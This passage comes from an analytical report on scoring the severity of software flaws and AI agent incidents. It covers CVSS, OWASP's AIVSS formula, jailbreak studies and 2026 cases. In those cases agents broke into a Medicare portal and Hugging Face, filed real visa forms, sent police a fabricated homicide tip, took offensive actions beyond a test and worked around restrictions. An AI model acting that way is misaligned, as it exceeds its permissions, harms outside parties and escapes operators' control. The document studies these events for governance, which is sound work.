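| Attack vector for a web browser flaw | 70% Network | 30% Local |
| Attack vector for a document reader flaw | 60% Local | 40% Network |
| Whether one type of website flaw needs another user's involvement | 76% yes | 24% no |
| The same question for a related type | 58% yes | 42% no |
| Scope, for each of five flaws | About 60% unchanged | About 40% changed |

Such disagreements can move a flaw into a different severity band. If Heartbleed's other ratings stay the same, changing the attack vector from Network to Local lowers its score from 7.5 (High) to 6.2 (Medium). Changing only the scope raises it to 8.6. Participants split on scope in almost the same proportions for every flaw, which suggests that they disagreed about the metric itself, and one compared asking ten people to getting "10 coin tosses".

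Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their flaws again. Of these, 68 per cent put at least one flaw in a different severity band, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43 per cent) changed band. Years of experience made no measurable difference, but participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30 per cent of participants had never read them.

These figures probably overstate overall disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and flaws that experts had described as difficult. NIST's own comparisons give a broader picture. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 10/02/2025* (2025) shows that GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and NIST's analysts agreed on 226 of 320 metric ratings, or 70.6 per cent. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) shows agreement on 237 of 256 ratings, or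 92.6 per cent, for HiddenLayer, a company that specialises in the security of AI systems. Even at the higher rate, many flaws could still receive different scores, because each has eight ratings. If each rating matched independently at that rate, all eight would match for only 54 per cent of flaws.

Most of the surveyed users knew that people score the same vulnerability differently, and still found CVSS useful. That position is defensible for a company that wants a rough order in which to fix its own flaws. It is harder to defend if a regulator or an insurer bases duties or payments on a difference of a few tenths of a point.

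### Attacks on language models

CVSS was designed for conventional software, and attacks on language models often have different results. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. If the model then gives dangerous advice, it may not have disclosed private data, altered records or stopped working. The harm depends on what someone does with the advice, which the three impact metrics don't measure.

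Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other rating systems to 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types. They had three language models rate every attack, combined the ratings, and checked the models' reasoning themselves. They then measured how much each CVSS metric varied, reasoning that a metric with the same value for every attack can't help rank them.

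Most of the metrics varied little. The attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks. Nearly all attacks that extract private information from a model had a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. Only attack complexity varied much within each type of attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that CVSS is poorly suited to these attacks and call for metrics designed for language models.

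Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. If nearly every attack comes over a network, a metric that records this is working correctly. The method may also have reduced the variation, because combining three ratings removes extremes and the models sometimes repeated values between attacks. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores under one of the other systems, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed three values. The study also contains arithmetic errors. It gives two jailbreaks a CVSS score of 7.2, but the formula gives 5.8 for their ratings. These errors don't affect the main finding, which concerns the separate metrics rather than the totals.

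### Adding an agent's affordances to the score

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is extending CVSS to cover AI agents with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS is still in development, and Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026.

OWASP reasons that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent than in ordinary software. If an attacker reaches a database through a passive reporting tool, what the tool can do limits the damage. An agent with the same flaw might also interpret the data and email it to a competitor. To account for this, an assessor scores ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column below is an interpretation and not part of OWASP's system.

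| Factor | What a score of 1 means | What it mainly increases |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | Likelihood |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | Severity |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | Likelihood |
| Context | Uses many signals from its surroundings to make decisions | Likelihood |
| Non-determinism | May act very differently on the same input | Likelihood |
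| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | Both |
| Persistence | Remembers information from one session to the next | Both |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts | Severity |
| Multi-agent | Works within a complex group of agents | Severity |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or workflow, or write and run code | Both |

The final score takes two steps:

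Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no protection to 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant over many conversations, so that it gives users inaccurate results. The flaw's CVSS score under version 4.0 is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and its direct impact is low. The ten factors add up to 6.5, a demonstration exists, and there is no effective protection:

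- Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- AIVSS score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw's rating rises from Low to High, and most of the score comes from the agent rather than the flaw. In such cases, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the flaw. The list of factors is useful here even if the total score is not, because it shows what an engineer could restrict.

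The AIVSS score changes when an agent loses access, unlike the AI companies' capability tiers. If a flaw in the bank's agent has a CVSS score of 6.0, the factors add up to 6, and a demonstration exists, the AIVSS score is 8.3. If the bank then takes away the login and requires approval for every change, the tools and autonomy factors both fall from 1 to 0, and the AIVSS score drops to 7.6. The CVSS score should fall too, since an attacker could no longer use the agent to stop payments.

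### Worse harm, or more likely harm

AIVSS measures both how much damage an attacker could do and how likely an attack is, and the total doesn't show how much each contributes. Broad tools mostly increase the potential damage, whereas the threat multiplier reflects the likelihood of an attack. Autonomy resembles controllability in ISO 26262, since it concerns whether a person has a chance to intervene. A score of 7.1 could represent a small harm that is quite likely or a larger one that is less likely, and an insurer would need to know which.

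Some affordances also count twice. In OWASP's example of an agent tricked into infecting internal systems, the agent's connection to development tools leads to a High rating for impact on other systems in the CVSS score. The same connection then adds full marks for tools and for multi-agent interaction.

The formula also compresses the range of scores. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores in all four bands, from Low to Critical, but their AIVSS scores are all High or Critical. The score for a water treatment agent that acts on false data and shuts off a city's supply rises from 6.9 to 9.2, below the 9.7 for an agent that keeps administrative credentials it should have lost. High scores have little room to rise, so a factor sum of 9 adds only 0.5 to a flaw that starts at 9.4. A flaw with no impact would have a CVSS score of 0, but the formula would raise it to 9.7 if the agent had full marks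 on every factor and a demonstration existed.

OWASP warns users that its scores are ordinal, that they shouldn't average them, and that they should treat scores within a band as equivalent. But its own calculation adds ordinal ratings. It counts limited tools exactly half as much as broad ones, and gives an agent's ability to take instructions in plain language the same weight as its ability to rewrite its own tools. The Carnegie Mellon critics' objection to CVSS applies more strongly here, because the maintainers of CVSS at least fitted its weights to ratings of real flaws. OWASP is also working on a version of the decision-tree method for AI agents, to use alongside the scores.

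### When an agent gains something new

OWASP doesn't need a new factor for each new tool, because its "tools" factor covers anything from a payment system login to a robot arm or a cloud computing account, and is broad enough to include products that don't exist yet. However, the factor soon reaches its maximum. If the bank's agent already scores 1 for tools and then gains control of the lending system, it still scores 1, although it can do much more damage. An assessor would have to capture the difference in the CVSS impact ratings, which may already be High.

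The factors also don't measure how skilled an agent is at tasks such as finding software flaws or deceiving people. An assessor can score many of them from the agent's design and permissions without running a capability test, but two agents with the same permissions and very different abilities could get the same total.

A new affordance or ability might need an eleventh factor, for example if agents could routinely hire people or buy computing power. Adding one would change existing scores. If the online assistant scored 0 on the new factor and OWASP divided by 11 instead of 10, its score would fall from 7.1 to 6.6, and the flaw would move from High to Medium even though neither the flaw nor the agent had changed. If OWASP kept dividing by 10, agents with the maximum score on every factor could exceed 100 per cent of the available uplift.

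The method has already changed once. An earlier proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, used a weighted sum of conventional metrics (25 per cent), metrics specific to AI (45 per cent) and impact (30 per cent). A score from that version can't be converted to the current scale for comparison without assessing the system again, just as Heartbleed's Partial rating couldn't be converted automatically from version 2 of CVSS.

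## AI agent incidents of 2026 on the existing scales

AIVSS rates a flaw in an agent whether or not the flaw has hurt anyone. Most of the other scales score only events. Several occurred in 2026, when AI agents acted on real websites and computer systems in ways that nobody had asked for. If the scales are comparable, an act should get the same score whether an agent or a person did it, and worse events should score higher than milder ones.

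### Four incidents

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate data on health spending, and iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the agent accessed "public and non-public files". The relevant affordance was a connection to the live internet. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the main public assessment of the harm. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that he believed "at this stage" that the agent had probably not accessed personal information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) adds that he called the direct effects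 minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, while Information Age puts it in June.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, and the model, which had access to live websites, submitted the real form on the State Department's site. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised.

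On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police tip form, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but had not forbidden forms in general. The tip was filtered as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that such cases involve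 real victims and grieving families.

OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, names GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype among the models involved. OpenAI had given them a benchmark meant to measure their maximum cyber capability. The breach depended on a route from the test environment to the outside world, and *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) attributes it to insufficient safeguards. The harm to Hugging Face was the intrusion and the work of responding to it. Experts quoted in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* were more concerned with preventing future attacks.

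### Low scores

In the table below, we rated these incidents unofficially on four scales. We treated each event as if California's law and the EU definition covered it, and we assumed that nobody was hurt and that no incident cost anywhere near $100 million. The MIT column uses MIT FutureTech's anchors, and the last column uses the Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale. We included the bank's outage for comparison.

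| Event | SB 53 | EU serious incident | MIT level | Money scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable | No | 1, or 2 if the response cost more than $10,000 | Too small to rate |
| Visa applications | Not reportable | No | 1 | Too small to rate |
| False police tip | Not reportable | No | 1 | Too small to rate |
| Hugging Face | Probably not reportable | Probably not | 2 or 3, depending on the cost of the response | Too small to rate |
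| Bank outage, $40 million | Not reportable | Probably not | 3 | Too small to rate |

The low scores for the visa applications and the police tip fit the harm done. The tip landed in a spam folder, and the effect on the police would have been the same if a prankster had sent it. In that sense, the scales allow incidents to be compared whether an AI or a person caused them.

The scales are much worse at separating mild events from worse ones. Three of the four columns give almost the same rating to a half-completed visa form as to a break-in at another company. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale can't distinguish accidents above its top level, and these scales have the same problem at the bottom. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses its lowest level even for incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so that level can include both a wasted hour and no harm.

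SB 53 excluded the 26 bank outages because of their cause, but it excludes these break-ins because they did too little damage. An unsupervised agent breaking into a government portal is arguably on the law's list of conduct. The Medicare and Hugging Face cases could still be reportable under the law's separate rule on deception. In the EU, the Code of Practice's category for serious cybersecurity breaches might suit both cases better than the definition of a serious incident, because that category doesn't require an injury.

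The Medicare score is also provisional. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. If investigators found that the agent had read patients' records in one of them, the privacy harm level would rise months after the event. The first score would have been wrong because the facts were incomplete, not because the scale was flawed, but a regulator that had relied on that score would have underreacted.

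### What could have happened

The obvious remedy is to record two scores, one for the harm done and one for the harm that could plausibly have followed. Gomez and colleagues did this for Moltbook's exposed database. For the agents of 2026, the difficulty is deciding how different from the real event the imagined one may be. Here are three worse versions of the Medicare breach:

| Imagined change | What an assessor must assume |
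|---|---|
| The non-public files contain patients' names | That a similar portal could hold such files |
| The agent changes the statistics as well as reading them | That its access allowed changes and that it might have made them |
| The agent enters a better-protected system that holds medical records | That it had the skill to get in |

Imagining that the files had contained names changes only the exposure, so it requires no judgement about the agent. Imagining that the agent got into a better-protected system requires a capability test or a guess. But investigators know from the incident that the agent could get into this portal. A rule could therefore limit the imagined event to systems that hold more sensitive data but are no better protected than the portal. The score would still depend on capability, but only on an ability the agent had already shown.

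The likely harm from the police tip depends more on the police than on the model. A false tip could lead officers to question an innocent person, but it would first have to get past the spam filter and convince whoever read it, and investigators would normally want other evidence too. Counting the safeguards that remained, as nuclear engineers do, would give a modest potential score and show that none of those safeguards belonged to Anthropic.

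The scores for actual and potential harm should stay separate. The US scoring system for cyber incidents, as described by the Cyber Policy Portal, takes a weighted average of the answers in several categories to produce a number from 0 to 100. If a similar system for AI gave actual and potential harm equal weight, a Medicare-type breach might score 5 for actual harm and 75 for potential harm, and a bank outage 70 and 10. Both would average 40, although the breach was nearly harmless and the outage cost $40 million.

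Another weakness of potential scores is that the developer usually knows most about what its agent could have done but also has the most to lose by admitting it. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to an engineer. If a company recorded "potential: level 4" beside "actual: level 1", its opponents could publicize the higher score. An outside body could set the potential score instead, but it would need access to the agent's logs and permissions.

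### A trigger that ignores damage

The other remedy is to ask whether the agent did something it wasn't allowed to do, instead of estimating damage. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA took this approach in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's term for advanced AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance so far on securing the environments where developers test models.

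The guidance defines an *SI control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set. The event doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. An event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, but didn't become one, is a control near miss.

A control incident is defined by its source, the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, information or a computer system, so one event can be both. The next table, again this reference's own application, compares the two types.

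| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Yes, if nobody told the agent to enter it | Yes |
| Visa applications | Yes, if 20 real forms are "significant" | No, on the State Department's account |
| False police tip | Arguable, because the instructions allowed some forms | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes, if nobody told the models to enter it | Yes |
| Bank outage | No, because the agent had permission to change the setting | Probably not |

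These definitions cover the events that barely registered on the harm scales, but exclude the only event known to have cost $40 million. A trigger based on lost control therefore can't replace a harm scale, but it is a better early warning because an investigator can apply it on the day of the event, without waiting for losses or imagining a worse version of what happened.

It also requires fewer assumptions about capabilities than a potential score does. An investigator needs to know what the operator told the agent, what access it had, and what it did, which are facts about affordances and conduct. These facts are fairly clear in the visa case, because Anthropic had assigned a practice form. They are less clear in Philadelphia, where people could dispute whether "submit nothing destructive" implied "don't send false information to the police". Most people would think it did, and the guidance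 does count implicit policies. But a company that gives vague instructions would have fewer undeniable incidents than a careful one, which gives companies a reason to be vague. The guidance partly addresses this by advising operators to state a task's scope and limits clearly.

A narrower trigger, unauthorised access to a computer system, would avoid arguments about what the operator meant. It would cover the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches but not the visa applications or the tip, because anyone is allowed to open those forms.

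The guidance also separates events that look identical from outside. If hidden text on a hostile web page makes an agent send the police a false tip, the guidance doesn't treat the agent's following an adversary's instruction as the primary cause of a control incident. The police would receive the same tip and spend the same time on it if the agent had sent it without an adversary's instruction. Hoefer defends the distinction because somebody is trying to make the system misbehave in only one of the cases. That matters to an engineer repairing the system, but it shouldn't affect a severity score.

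The guidance says little about severity. It notes that control incidents "may range in severity" according to factors such as the agent's actions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems, and that some of the ten practices may apply only to more severe incidents. The agencies ask each organisation to establish its own severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Until that work is done, one developer could rate an incident as severe when another would rate it as moderate.

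The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on related problems. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November on a workshop that more than 400 people attended in May. NIST plans to update its guidelines for responding to cyber incidents and clarify who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users. Matias and Zhang warn that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing AI incidents.

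### How the companies grade incidents

OpenAI's internal response plan contains procedures for deciding whether an event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, but the company's public framework doesn't give the severity levels. OpenAI says the plan's definitions are meant for operational decisions, so they may work well inside the company, but outsiders can't use them to compare the Medicare breach with other incidents.

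Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In judging how severe the cases were, Anthropic pointed to the models' behaviour. They kept trying to solve the exercise, in some cases tried to stop, and never tried to hide the evidence. Each case also involved only a single copy of Claude.

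All of this concerns what the event reveals about the model rather than how much damage was done. A developer has good reason to care about that, because a model that hides its tracks is more worrying than one that blunders into the wrong server, even if both cause a $10,000 clean-up. The two events would get the same grade for damage, though, because the victim has to pay $10,000 either way.

Conduct is also hard to separate from capability. A model that hides nothing may be candid or bad at hiding things. Working with other copies of itself also takes some ability, so a weaker model with the same inclination could receive a milder grade.

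The strongest mitigating fact is that the models believed they were in a simulation, but Anthropic's own follow-up test weakens it. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, including the police tip. Anthropic described their real-world impact as minimal. It separately judged the behaviour significantly less severe "from an alignment and security perspective" than the earlier break-ins. So the company already assesses both harm and conduct, but it publishes no severity levels for either.

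The Philadelphia police and Albanese both objected to the late disclosure of these events, but none of the four harm scales counts delay. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip. California's 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, so those weeks would not have counted toward it even if the tip had been reportable.

Finding such events is a large task. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and missed a set that also turned out to have internet access. It later searched about 481 million. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of those, or 1.9 per cent, for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found no further cases "of similar or worse severity". A developer that searched less would have found fewer incidents and appeared safer on any scale.

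### The same model with more permissions

The incidents of 2026 suggest that any classification made in advance should include permissions, because two copies of the same model pose different hazards if only one of them has a login.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Without internet access, the same model could have had the same intentions in every run and affected nobody outside the exercise. The institute and Anthropic have since restricted what models can reach during tests without changing their capabilities. The institute no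 longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has suspended live access in all its internal evaluations.

The bank could rate its agent's permissions by how much harm one mistake could do. If the agent controlled every payment, its worst mistake might cost $40 million, which is level 3 on MIT FutureTech's anchors. If the agent could change settings for only 1% of branches at a time, and losses were spread evenly, the same mistake would cost $400,000, or level 2. The bank can apply the harm scale this way before any harm has occurred, and doing so requires knowing more about the bank than about the model.

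The method works as long as the permissions hold. Several of Anthropic's October cases involved Claude working around a restriction, and the federal guidance tells developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. A clerk with access to one branch will usually stay there, but a capable agent is limited only by what it can reach, which depends partly on its skill. Permissions are therefore a good basis for rating a weak agent, but they give only a minimum rating for a strong one. The bank would need at least one capability test to find out whether its limits would stop this agent.

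Matias and Zhang argue that rules should take account of autonomy, deployment context and tool use, because a threshold based on training compute can't account for agents. They report that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. The evidence from these incidents supports their proposal. Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip using ordinary writing skills and a form it could submit, and raising or lowering the compute threshold would not have changed that. The proposal is harder to apply to open-weight models, because whoever downloads one sets its permissions, and its developer may never see them.

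### Many small acts by copies

The 20 visa applications could count as one incident, because they came from the same sort of failure, or as 20, because each was filed separately. Gomez and colleagues would count two, because they group incidents with the same technical cause only within a 30-day window, which separates the application in May from the 19 in August.

Anthropic's own counts vary in a similar way. The company counts the nine runs at the UK institute as one incident and its earlier break-ins as four, for a total of five, although those break-ins all took place in tests built by the same partner. Counting every run separately would give at least 13, and grouping the runs by who built the tests would give two. Anyone comparing developers by number of incidents would need to know which rule each developer used.

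When each act does almost no harm, the rule has little effect on severity until the number of copies grows. Twenty applications that nobody processed are still close to harmless when added together. Matias and Zhang note that Meta's Muse agents quickly reached more than four million users. If one in 40 of those agents filed a false form, and each form took $50 of an official's time, the total cost would be $5 million. The 100,000 forms would be at level 3 on MIT FutureTech's anchors if counted together, but each would be at level 1 if counted separately.

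A shared model is a reason to add the incidents together, but not a sufficient one, as with the thefts at the 26 banks. The federal definition allows "one or more" agents to take part in a control incident but doesn't specify when separate events should be combined. The older US scoring system for cyber incidents does include a check for whether incidents are connected and should count as a campaign. For agents, that check would have to come before the scoring. MIT's tracker rates each incident by itself, so 100,000 separate reports would add 100,000 entries at the lowest level.
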